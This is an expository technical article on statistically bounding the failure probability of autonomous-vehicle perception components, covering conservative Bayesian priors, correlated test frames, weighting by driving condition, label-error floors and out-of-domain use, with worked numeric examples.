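The two-point prior is the worst case for judging whether *p* is below *L*, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using it to forecast the number of failures. After 100 failure-free encounters in the detector example, it gives an expected failure probability of 0.00018. A different prior that fits the same beliefs, with its bad component at about 0.01, gives 0.00049, so a forecast from the two-point prior would be too low by a factor of 2.7.

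Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a conservative forecast of software reliability. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and states how likely the true value is to fall in each. The forecast is the lowest probability, over all priors that fit these statements, that the software will handle its next *m* uses without a failure.

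Salako and Muhammad use it to examine the flat prior. Under a flat prior, software that has handled 4,602 demands without a failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then keep only the flat prior's probabilities for three intervals and let its shape inside them vary. In the worst case, the same conclusion requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where the intervals meet, and two other claims that a flat prior supports with 4,602 demands require up to 52,000. The assessor's stated beliefs agree with the flat prior throughout, so the roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from assuming a smooth shape within the intervals, which nobody had a reason to do.

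When software fails a test, engineers often repair the fault and start counting again from zero. The same results show that, under the flat prior, this is less strict than keeping the failure in the count and giving no credit for the repair. Keeping the failure requires 9,229 demands in total, while starting again never requires more than 9,204.

### Changed vehicles and new places

Developers often want to carry a record over to a new version or a new city. Zhao and colleagues extend the method by adding one belief: with probability φ, the new version is no worse than the old one. After *m* old and *n* new miles without a death, the probability that the new version meets the limit is at least

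> *G* / (*G* + *B* + *S*)

where

- *G* = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ, for the case in which both versions meet the goal;
- *B* = (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ, for the case in which both are just too dangerous;
- *S* = (1 − φ)(1 − *p*₀)ᵐ(1 − *L*)ⁿ, for the case in which the old version was almost perfect and the update spoiled it.

Miles driven by the old version reduce *B* but have practically no effect on *S*, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. Only miles driven by the new version can rule out a harmful update. If θ + φ is 1 or less, the lower bound is zero.

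Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that it needed for its own claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. With 99% belief it needs about 19 million miles, and with 80% belief around 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The difference arises because the assessor began with a 90% belief that the old version met the goal, but has only a belief about how the new version compares with the old one. A longer record for the old version eventually increases the miles the new one needs, because that record best fits the case where the old version was almost perfect and the new one is worse.

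Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the new setting its own prior belief. Their example is a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city, where the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. For each season, the assessor has 80% belief that the failure probability is at most 0.0001, and has 90% belief that summer is no worse than winter. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises the guaranteed probability of meeting a 0.001 limit from 84.4% to 89.9%.

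Those percentages look too high for the beliefs as stated. Consider a prior with four possibilities:

| Probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | just above 0.001 | just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

This prior satisfies all three beliefs, yet with it the same 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios give only 84.7%. The summer scenarios alone give 82.7%, so the winter evidence adds only about two percentage points. Anyone who wants to use the method in a safety case should recalculate the bound first.

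### Misses, false alarms and missing detail

A conservative result can still be too optimistic if the test log leaves something out. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows or overrides the car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

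Suppose the assessor believes that the monitor's total failure probability cannot be below some tiny value, but sets no such limit for each kind of failure. These beliefs allow a prior in which the only adequate monitor is one whose rare failures are all false alarms. If the log records a missed danger, the monitor under test must be inadequate under this prior, and the guaranteed probability that it is adequate drops permanently to zero. If the log records only "one failure", without its kind, the same assessor can recover 95% with a finite amount of further driving, so the less detailed log gives the more favourable answer.

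When the assessor also sets a lower limit for each kind of failure, recovery becomes possible whether or not the log gives the kind of failure, but it takes far more decisions if the log does. In one of their scenarios, after about 9 × 10¹¹ failure-free decisions and one failure, the monitor needs another 10¹³ if the log gives the kind of failure, about a thousand times more than if it doesn't. These are extreme targets, and the gap would be narrower for an ordinary detector. Their remedy works at any scale. If the log does not distinguish the failures, the assessor calculates the result for every possible split and uses the lowest.

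Evidence for the lower limits is easier to find for perception than for most software. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, all of which still made errors. They also stress that the guarantee covers only the evidence and statistical model used in the calculation. Popov had earlier shown this for vehicles with several operating modes, where a conservative analysis that ignored the modes was sometimes more optimistic than an ordinary Bayesian analysis that included them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) relaxes the assumption that successive trials are independent, and Herd and colleagues estimate a separate failure probability for each driving situation.

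### The case for and against Bayesian claims

Berk and colleagues prefer Bayesian results because a posterior directly gives the probability that a component meets its target, and because the model is easier to extend to several sensors or kinds of weather.

Another argument for Bayesian inference is that ignoring prior knowledge is also a choice. For example, a classical bound doesn't take into account an independently verified backup. With Bayesian inference, the assessor can include that knowledge in the prior, where others can see and dispute it.

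Critics reply that an assessor can recount the failures in a test but cannot check by experiment whether θ should have been 90% or 70%. Choosing 70% rather than 90% lengthens the detector's test from 830 encounters to more than 2,000. The developer, who knows the system best, also gains most from a high θ. Formal procedures for questioning experts help somewhat, and American nuclear regulators have used them to estimate quantities for which they lacked enough data. Salako and Muhammad write in their 2026 paper that such procedures make a judgement transparent and less prone to bias, but that there is no true prior for them to uncover. Their 2025 paper lists how best to turn mixed evidence into prior beliefs as an open problem.

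The beta and gamma updates depend only on the number of failures and the amount of testing, so the posterior is the same whether the team fixed the length of the test in advance or stopped when the result looked good. Some Bayesians count this as an advantage, but Berk and colleagues tell teams to fix the length beforehand. Their advice is better for a safety limit, because extending a test still gives inadequate components extra chances to pass.

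Conservative inference answers part of the criticism because it removes the unexamined shape of the prior and leaves one or two numbers that people can discuss. Zhao and colleagues argue that it is useful even when the result is disappointing, because it shows the gap between the evidence and the claim. However, it cannot ensure that θ is correct, and the word "conservative" may lead readers to assume that someone has already corrected for optimism.

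The formula is probably most useful in reverse, with an assessor taking a finished test and calculating the θ that the claim requires, rather than choosing θ and calculating how much testing is needed. After 2,995 failure-free encounters, a 95% probability of meeting the 0.001 limit requires 56% prior belief that the system meets the stricter goal of 0.0001. After 830, it requires 90%. A reviewer who is unsure whether 90% is the right number may still be able to judge whether the design evidence comes close to supporting it.

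## Handling dependent frames and differing driving conditions

Most of the bounds in the previous sections assume that trials are independent and share one failure probability. Road data break both assumptions, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene and a detector that works well in sunshine may fail in fog. A team that ignores this will greatly overestimate the strength of its test evidence.

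### How much one frame is worth

Suppose a team tests a detector on 100 frames from each of 1,000 drives and sees no failures. If the 100,000 frames were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 / 100,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ per frame. However, *TRIM* (2026) reports that misses often develop gradually, for example as an object becomes more hidden. A monitor that tracked a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames recognised failures better than an otherwise matched single-frame monitor, an advantage it would not have had if the frames were independent.

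Let ρ be the correlation between failures in two frames of the same drive. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated, and 1 if all frames of a drive fail or succeed together. For a drive with *m* frames, the variance of the number of failures is

> *mp*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = *mp*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.5,

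> 100,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 100,000 / 50.5 ≈ 1,980

The bound is then 3 / 1,980, or 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is fifty times higher.

Suppose a detector works perfectly on most drives and fails in a random half of the frames on the rest. A thousand flawless drives show only that fewer than three drives in 1,000 are bad, so up to 0.15% of all frames could still be failures. For rare failures and a flawless test, this is about the highest bound that the correlation allows. Other failure patterns with the same correlation are easier to detect. If half of all failures were isolated and the other half came from drives in which every frame failed, the bound would be about 0.006%.

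Recording more frames per drive hardly helps. With 200 frames from each drive, the effective sample size rises only from 1,980 to 1,990 independent frames, whereas doubling the number of drives would double it.

The correlation is hard to estimate from a flawless test, because there are no failures to analyze. A team could use harmless errors, such as misses of distant pedestrians, but dangerous failures may cluster differently. The safest choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each drive as one trial. In this example, that only doubles the bound, to 0.003.

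### Counting encounters and runs of errors

Counting encounters instead of frames accounts for the dependence between frames within each approach to an object. Encounters on the same drive are still dependent because they share the weather and any dirt on the lens, so the design effect applies again, with encounters in place of frames. If each of the 1,000 drives has ten encounters with a correlation of 0.05, the 10,000 encounters provide about as much information as 6,900 independent ones.

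The team also needs a rule for when an encounter counts as failed. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) score errors by what they would make the car do, then combine the scores over each object's whole track. For a phantom object, the score is the total speed the car would lose. For a missed one, it is the hardest braking the car would need. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error, so a simple count would consist mostly of noncritical errors. They propose using the scores to find errors worth examining, and warn that the scores do not replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

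Berk and colleagues count runs of consecutive errors. The sensor in their example takes a measurement every 0.05 seconds. They attribute the dependence between measurements to causes that last a few seconds, such as a gust of rain, a low sun or an object that reflects little light. In their notation, λ₁ is the rate at which runs of errors begin, λ₂ is the rate of runs with at least two errors, and so on:

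> λⱼ = λⱼ₋₁ × probability that a run of *j* − 1 errors continues

Suppose that an error follows one in 10,000 correct measurements, and that each run of errors has a 90% chance of continuing at every step. About 0.1% of all measurements are then wrong, and runs begin 7.2 times an hour. In the stopped-car scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 14 consecutive misses lead to a crash. Runs of at least that length would occur at a rate of λ₁₄ = 7.2 × 0.9¹³, or about 1.8 per hour. If errors were independent at the same 0.1% rate, even a run of five would occur only about once in 1.6 million years.

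A developer who knows how long a run of errors must be to be dangerous can count those runs directly, without modeling the dependence between errors within a run. Long runs are rare and usually far apart, so the Poisson bound applies approximately, although one storm could cause several. The definition of a run must also match how the vehicle uses the data. A single correct measurement can split a run of 14 errors into two shorter ones, but it may not be enough for the car to recover.

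### Doubts about independence in a Bayesian claim

The formula for conservative Bayesian inference in the previous section also assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022) drop this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Their model has two unknowns: the probability of failure, and the probability that a failure follows another failure. Trials are independent if the two are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. The assessor states a prior belief that failures cluster, and the method again uses the least favourable prior that fits.

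In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. Assuming independence, the 99% bound on its failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. A prior belief in clustering of just 0.35% raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,100 times higher.

The least favourable prior assigns this small belief to a system that either works every time or fails every time. If its failure probability is just above the limit, it will almost certainly pass a test of any length without a failure, so testing cannot rule it out. As the test gets longer, a good system that fails occasionally becomes a less likely explanation for a perfect record.

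The effect is easy to see in the detector example from the previous section, where an assessor has 90% belief (θ) in a failure probability of at most 0.0001 (ε) and needs to show that it is below 0.001 (*L*). If *d* is the prior belief in clustering, the guaranteed probability of meeting the limit is very nearly

> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − *d*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ + *d*(1 − *L*)]

| Failure-free encounters | No belief in clustering | 1% belief in clustering |
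|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% |

After about 5,000 encounters, further success lowers the assessor's confidence. There are ordinary reasons to distrust a very long perfect record. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that happen to be too easy and a checking procedure that overlooks failures.

Evidence that limits how much failures cluster will remove such doubts, but more flawless testing will not. If the assessor in the example could show that one failure is followed by another at most 90% of the time, the guaranteed probability after 50,000 encounters would be 98.9% instead of 37.8%.

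A few failures can also help, because they show that the system does not always behave the same way. After enough further successes, confidence can approach certainty. However, each failure greatly lengthens the test, and consecutive failures lengthen it more than isolated ones. If the assessor believes in clustering at least as strongly as in the system meeting its goal, a few isolated failures reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, however long testing continues. Salako and Zhao find that confidence never falls like this for software that could be free of faults, but they do not expect a vehicle that relies on machine learning to be fault-free.

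### Weighting situations by how often they occur

Weather and light last longer than a gust of rain, and they change the failure probability itself. If *w*ₛ is the share of encounters that take place in situation *s*, and *p*ₛ is the failure probability there, then

> overall failure probability = Σ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ

Berk and colleagues apply the same sum to failures per hour for a region that is sunny 65% of the time, cloudy 15%, rainy 15% and snowy 5%. They divide their 19.2 million test hours in the same proportions. If the sensor makes no errors in those hours, the pooled result supports their target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour.

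Snow accounts for 960,000 of those hours, which on their own give a credible bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶, twenty times the target. A sensor that failed at this rate in snow and never in other weather would just meet the target in the test region, but in a region with snow 20% of the time, its overall failure rate would be four times the target.

A team that wants its claim to hold after such a change has to bound the failure rate in each situation separately, which loosens the overall bound. Suppose a detector completes 3,000 encounters without a failure, and the team divides them among three situations in proportion to their shares. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the team allots a third of it to each bound, which raises the numerator of each bound from 3.00 to 4.09. Each situation then adds 4.09 / 3,000 to the weighted sum, because its weight and its number of tests are both proportional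 to its share. The total is 0.0041, about four times the pooled bound of 0.001. With ten situations, it would be almost eighteen times the pooled bound.

The pooled bound is still correct for a road with the same mix of situations as the test. Separate bounds are harder to establish, but they protect against a different mix.

The shares are also estimates. If ten of 200 logged encounters were in fog, the best estimate of fog's share is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8.5%. A cautious team would use the higher figure, which increases fog's contribution by 70%, and would reduce its overall confidence further to allow for the chance that this bound is wrong.

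### Keeping situations apart with subjective logic

Herd and colleagues developed CUBICS to keep a separate record for each situation. It uses *subjective logic*, a way of calculating with opinions that state how much evidence supports them. If a detector succeeds *r* times and fails *s* times in a situation, the opinion consists of

> belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
>
> disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
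>
> uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Before any tests, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as results accumulate. The assessor estimates the probability of success by multiplying the uncertainty by a base rate, normally 0.5, and adding the result to the belief. With that base rate, an opinion is another way of writing the beta distribution that results from a flat prior. Subjective logic also has rules for combining opinions. One of them merges the opinions about all situations into an overall opinion, weighting each by how often its situation is thought to occur.

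If the system cannot determine which situation it is in, CUBICS splits the result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 failures in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tried this on YOLOv12, a recent object detector, which they trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. They sorted the dataset's 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day, and counted each labelled person as one trial.

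| Situation | People found | People missed | Share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% | 0.083 |

*Recall*, the share of people detected, is far below any safety target. But it is measured on single images and gives people who were far away or mostly hidden the same weight as someone directly in front of the car, so one minus recall is not the failure probability per encounter.

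The poor result in fog barely shows in the pooled figure. If the 22 people were independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for recall in fog would run from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall 65%. But several may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken the evidence. Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting the detector's use in such conditions or collecting more data on them. The interval seems low enough to justify a restriction straight away.

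Combining the separate opinions into one left expected recall at 65.3% but raised uncertainty to about 21 times the pooled value. The combined opinion is equivalent to about 1,150 trials instead of 24,650. Because uncertainty is inversely proportional to the number of trials and interval width to its square root, the interval is only about 4.6 times wider, at roughly ±2.8 percentage points instead of ±0.6.

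Even that may be too cautious for average recall on roads with the same mix of conditions as the dataset, because a pooled random sample already reflects how often each condition occurs. The wider interval makes more sense when the condition weights come from outside the dataset or could change.

Small samples also make the method sensitive to the base rate. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased expected recall in fog from 21.7% to 28.3%, but barely affected the clear-day result. For trucks in fog at night, the dataset had one example, which the detector missed. The opinion still gave an expected recall of 33%, which came entirely from the base rate.

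Mislabelled conditions can distort results more. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other conditions and concluded that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between conditions. But where there is little test data, this blurring can hide a serious weakness. Mislabelling only 1% of the people seen on clear days as people in fog at dawn or dusk would raise the apparent recall in that fog from 23% to about 51%.

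### Splitting the input space into cells

A much finer division is possible for networks that classify images. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the space of possible inputs itself. They weight each part by the *operational profile*, a probability distribution that describes how often each input will occur in use. Their method has four steps:

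1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The smallest distance between examples with different labels determines the size.
2. Estimate each cell's weight, which is the chance that the next input falls in it, by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the network gets wrong. This measures local robustness, meaning how well the network copes with small changes to an input.
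4. Multiply each cell's error probability by its weight and add up the results.

Both factors are estimates, and the method carries the uncertainty of both into the final bound. For a cell with weight *w* and error probability *p*, the variance of the product is

> *p*² Var(*w*) + *w*² Var(*p*) + Var(*w*) Var(*p*)

The variance of the total is the sum of the cell variances, and the upper bound is the estimate plus a suitable number of standard deviations.

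Dong and colleagues first tried this method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated an error probability of 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%. But on ordinary test data, the same network had an error rate of 1.8%, almost four times the upper bound. They attribute the gap to the network's robustness, but two of the method's assumptions probably also contribute.

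A cell without data has no known label, so the method uses the majority vote of the network's predictions as the true label. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there. The method also treats errors in the cell weights as independent. But the smoothing spreads each data point over a distance of about 50 cells, so neighbouring weights tend to be too high or too low together. As with frames from the same drive, ignoring this dependence makes the bound too tight.

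Images have too many cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from the compressed data, and test only a sample of cells around existing images. For normally trained networks, the average error in these cells was higher than the ordinary test error, so the method can reveal fragility that a standard test misses.

The method of Dong and colleagues still assumes that the collected data represent real use, although they acknowledge that developers often balance their training data instead. It also assumes that successive inputs are independent, so a result for single images does not carry over directly to video. The image experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, and the case studies involved an underwater vehicle and a ground robot, so the method's performance on road scenes remains to be shown.

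### How finely to divide the conditions

Dividing driving conditions more finely reveals more weaknesses but leaves less evidence for each situation. Eight conditions with three values each produce 6,561 situations, and testing all of them against a limit of 0.001 would take almost 20 million flawless encounters in total. If the division is too coarse, failures can cluster unnoticed within a situation. Herd and colleagues give the example of people in dark clothing at night. They suggest hierarchical models, which use evidence from one situation to inform estimates for similar ones, but a team then has to justify treating those situations as similar.

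Rare conditions can have looser limits. If fog accounts for 1% of encounters, a failure probability of 0.01 in fog adds 0.0001 to the overall failure probability, and 300 fog encounters without a failure are enough to support that limit. However, people who cross the road in fog may then face a much higher risk than everyone else. A separate category for a condition is most useful where the detector probably behaves differently and the condition's share of driving could change, or where the car could respond by slowing down.

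*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes that test reports should state which conditions have too little data. Hüger asked a language model to suggest dangerous conditions for pedestrian detection, reviewed the list by hand, and kept six that simple image measurements and a detector's outputs could identify. Among 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset, only two showed night or low light and three showed glare, too few for any method of selecting frames to produce a meaningful result for either condition.

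Hüger then compared 200 random frames with the 200 that scored highest for risk. The share of frames that both showed one of the listed conditions and contained a missed pedestrian was 34.0% in the random sample and 98.5% in the high-risk sample. Much of this difference follows from the definition, because only about 37% of all frames showed any listed condition, and the share in a random sample could hardly be higher than that. The selection is useful for finding failures to study, but it does not give a failure probability for the road because it deliberately picks difficult frames.

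### Situations nobody listed

A list of situations, like a list of hazards, can be incomplete, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall result does not account for missing situations. A team can add a residual category and assume that the component always fails in it. If reviewers check 30,000 randomly recorded encounters and find none outside the list, the 95% upper bound on this category's weight is 0.0001.

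This works only if reviewers can tell when an encounter does not fit any category. If the categories are based on weather and time of day, every encounter fits somewhere, so an overturned lorry on a sunny afternoon counts as "clear day". If the team draws its test encounters at random from real driving, such surprises appear in the test about as often as on the road, and the pooled bound covers them without anyone having to list them. Test cases built from the list leave them out, so a team that uses such cases should also test on randomly recorded driving.

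## Correcting for wrong labels, use outside the domain and later changes

Even a large test on randomly recorded driving assumes that its labels are right, that the car stays in its operational design domain, and that neither the roads nor the network changes. Kläs and colleagues show how to relax the first two assumptions in their stop-sign example. Each correction changes how many misses the test may allow.

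### The stop-sign example in full

The corrections start from the limit given earlier for public streets in Germany, which is a failure probability of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence. This limit allows fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images.

In use, some images will come from outside the domain, because the driver has crossed into France or because Germany has introduced a new sign design. Let *s* be the failure probability inside the domain and *q* the share of images from outside it. By the law of total probability,

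> overall failure probability = *s*(1 − *q*) + (failure probability outside) × *q*

Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and set the failure probability there to 1. For *q* they use 0.0005, an estimate that combines fleet records of where vehicles drive, the past rate of sign changes and expert judgement. The target then requires

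> *s* ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

This allows only about 106 misses in the test instead of 149.

A runtime monitor relaxes the limit again. If it flags a share *d* of the failures inside the domain, only the rest count:

> overall failure probability ≤ *s*(1 − *q*)(1 − *d*) + *q*

A network with a failure probability of 0.002 misses about 200 signs in the test. Suppose the monitor flags 85 of these. That is 42.5%, but the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is only about 30%. With *d* = 0.30, the limit on *s* rises to 0.0021. (The published formula has 1 − *q* − *d* in place of the product, which makes no visible difference here.)

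The car can also use satellite positioning to detect that it has left Germany. If half of all use outside the domain happens abroad and the car detects 99% of that half, the undetected part of *q* falls to about 0.00025 and the limit rises to 0.0025.

Wrong labels have the opposite effect. A failure either shows up in the test results or stays hidden behind a wrong label. If *m* is the failure probability measured against the labels, and *f* is the share of wrong labels, then

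> *s* ≤ *m* + *f*

This assumes that every wrong label hides a failure, which is pessimistic, but the images that people label wrongly are often hard for networks too. An *f* of 0.001 uses up half of the original target before the test begins, so the test must show fewer than 64 misses instead of 149.

| The argument allows for | Limit with perfect labels | Limit with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
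| Misses in the test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the domain as well | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor that catches 30% of failures as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Satellite positioning as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The last two limits in the right-hand column are too high. The calculation applies the monitor's 30% catch rate to failures hidden by wrong labels as well, but the team could measure that rate only on failures that the labels revealed. If the monitor catches none of the hidden failures, the limits fall from 0.0011 to 0.0007 and from 0.0015 to 0.0011.

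### Several bounds, one error allowance

The example also doesn't divide the error allowance among the estimates. Kläs and colleagues use 99.99% confidence for each bound and for the result. But the full argument uses four estimates, for the misses, the monitor, the labels and the use outside the domain. If each has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 99.96%.

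Restoring 99.99% confidence overall requires 99.9975% confidence for each estimate, which lowers the basic limit only slightly, from 149 misses to about 144. A harder problem is that *q* depends on expert judgement, which can hardly support 99.99% confidence.

A team can avoid one of the four bounds by counting only the misses that came without a warning. In the example, 115 of the 200 misses came without a warning, and the 99.99% bound on their probability is 0.0016. Multiplying separate bounds for the misses and the monitor gives 0.0018.

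Separate bounds also become less useful as the network improves, because there are fewer failures on which to test the monitor. If the test produced only 20 misses and the monitor flagged nine of them (45%), the lower bound on the monitor's detection rate would be about 11%.

### The floor under the claim

More test images reduce the statistical uncertainty in *m* but do not reduce *f*. With 0.1% wrong labels and no misses, 100,000 images support a claimed failure probability of 0.0011, and ten million support one of 0.0010. Unless a team measures and corrects its label errors, it cannot claim a failure probability below its label error rate.

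For stop signs, the most dangerous label error is a sign that nobody marked. Its image never enters a test set made up of images with marked signs, so the test cannot show whether the network would miss it. The opposite error, a label where there is no sign, makes the network look worse than it is.

The error rate of the labels also needs testing. To show with 99.99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, reviewers would have to check about 9,200 randomly chosen images and find no mistakes. The reviewers' own oversights then limit how low an error rate the check can establish.

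### How often driving datasets are wrong

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled several image collections, including the widely used street-scene datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. At least 11 people judged each object. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) compared the original labels for KITTI's pedestrians with new ones under several definitions of an error. For lidar, *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025) gives a minimum error rate for individual measurement points in nuScenes, another driving dataset.

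| Dataset | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Any visible object without a label | 41.5% |
| KITTI | Clear object, at least 40 pixels high, without a label | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | Any visible object without a label | 11.1% |
| Cityscapes | Clear object, at least 40 pixels high, without a label | 3.6% |
| KITTI pedestrians | Missing or badly placed label | 18% to 49% |
| KITTI pedestrians, relabelled | Missing label | 0.5% |
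| nuScenes validation data | Wrongly labelled lidar point | at least 5.69% |

The 41.5% includes areas that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled, so it overstates their carelessness. The rows for large, clear objects matter more for braking, and the percentages in those rows are still 24 to 36 times the 0.1% in the stop-sign example.

Label errors can change a measured result substantially. When Penquitt and colleagues scored a YOLOv8 detector against the new KITTI labels, its average precision fell from 74.7% to 26.7%. On Cityscapes, the average precision of the same type of detector rose from 38.1% to 44.4%. Missing labels can hide misses, but they also make correct detections count as false alarms, so nobody can tell in advance whether correcting the labels will raise or lower the score.

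Position labels can also be wrong. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to complete a scan, and a car at motorway speed moves three metres in that time. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found that labellers had often fitted the box to where the object was at some other moment in the scan. They corrected the boxes so that each object followed a physically possible path. In two public datasets and one private one, the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, with the largest errors for fast objects. Such labels cannot be used to check whether a detector meets SMIRK's 50-centimetre limit on position errors. The label errors are systematic, so they do not average out over a larger test.

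The labelling error rate is probably lower per encounter than per image. A labeller who misses a distant pedestrian in one frame will often mark the same person in a frame from a second later, and someone can then trace that person back through the earlier frames.

### What relabelling costs

Careful relabelling is affordable. In the 2025 study, Penquitt and colleagues needed about 104 seconds of work to draw each box and 125 seconds to confirm that it contained a pedestrian. At the €4.50 an hour they paid, each box cost about €0.29. If stop signs took as long as pedestrians, relabelling 100,000 of them would take about 6,300 hours and cost €29,000. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that the original labelling of nuScenes took about 7,937 hours and cost $100,000.

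The errors that remain after relabelling are a bigger obstacle than its price. In a random sample of 200 relabelled images, experts found 377 pedestrians with a box and two still without one. About 0.5% of pedestrians in the sample were therefore unlabelled, and because the sample is so small, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7%. Even 0.5% is more than twice the entire target of 0.002 (0.2%).

The cheapest relabelling procedure, in which people answered only "is this a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred errors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

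Automatic searches for label errors also take less work than a full review, because people check only the places where a detector's output differs from the labels. But the methods in the 2025 study missed up to 66% of the errors, and the ones they miss are the most dangerous for a safety claim. If a pedestrian is missing from both the labels and the detector's output, the search doesn't flag the error.

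A better use of the budget is to relabel a random part of the test set carefully and measure what share of the newly found objects the network also missed. The team can then use that share instead of assuming that the network missed them all. With their confidence thresholds set very low, the two detectors in the 2025 study found 56% and 79% of the clear pedestrians whose original labels were missing or badly placed. If a network reliably found three-quarters of the unlabelled objects at the threshold used in the car, the floor would fall to a quarter of the label error rate.

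### Why nobody can measure the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that recognised every input from outside the domain would remove *q* from the calculation. Many monitors compare each new image with the training or test data and warn if it looks too different. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them but see no reasonable way to justify a number for their detection rate.

A team can measure how often the monitor raises a false warning because it has a representative sample of images from inside the domain. The team has no such sample from outside the domain. It can collect images of French signs, images of snow and images taken through damaged lenses, but the detection rate in use is an average over all the out-of-domain conditions that will occur, weighted by how often each occurs. The team doesn't know the full set of conditions or their frequencies.

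Suppose a monitor flags 99% of the unfamiliar images in a team's collection. If 40% of the unfamiliar images on the road are of a kind the team never thought of, and the monitor flags only 10% of these, its detection rate on the road is about 63%. A larger collection of the same kinds of image would not reveal the problem.

Satellite positioning is different because it detects one well-understood way of leaving the domain, which is crossing its geographic border. The team knows where that border is and can test how accurately the car locates itself.

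### Accuracy in other weather and other places

Setting the failure probability to 1 outside the domain seems pessimistic, since a detector does not stop working entirely when the car crosses the French border. Recent studies show how much accuracy it may lose outside the domain.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in other conditions. The table gives the range of losses in average precision, relative to each detector's result in clear weather.

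| Condition | Mean of four classes | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 0–0.5% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

The mean gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, although the night images contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. Buses and trucks account for much of the loss at night. In fog, the mean obscures a loss of about a tenth for people because results improve for some of the larger vehicles. The clear and adverse images also come from different datasets, so the losses reflect differences in streets, cameras and labelling as well as weather.

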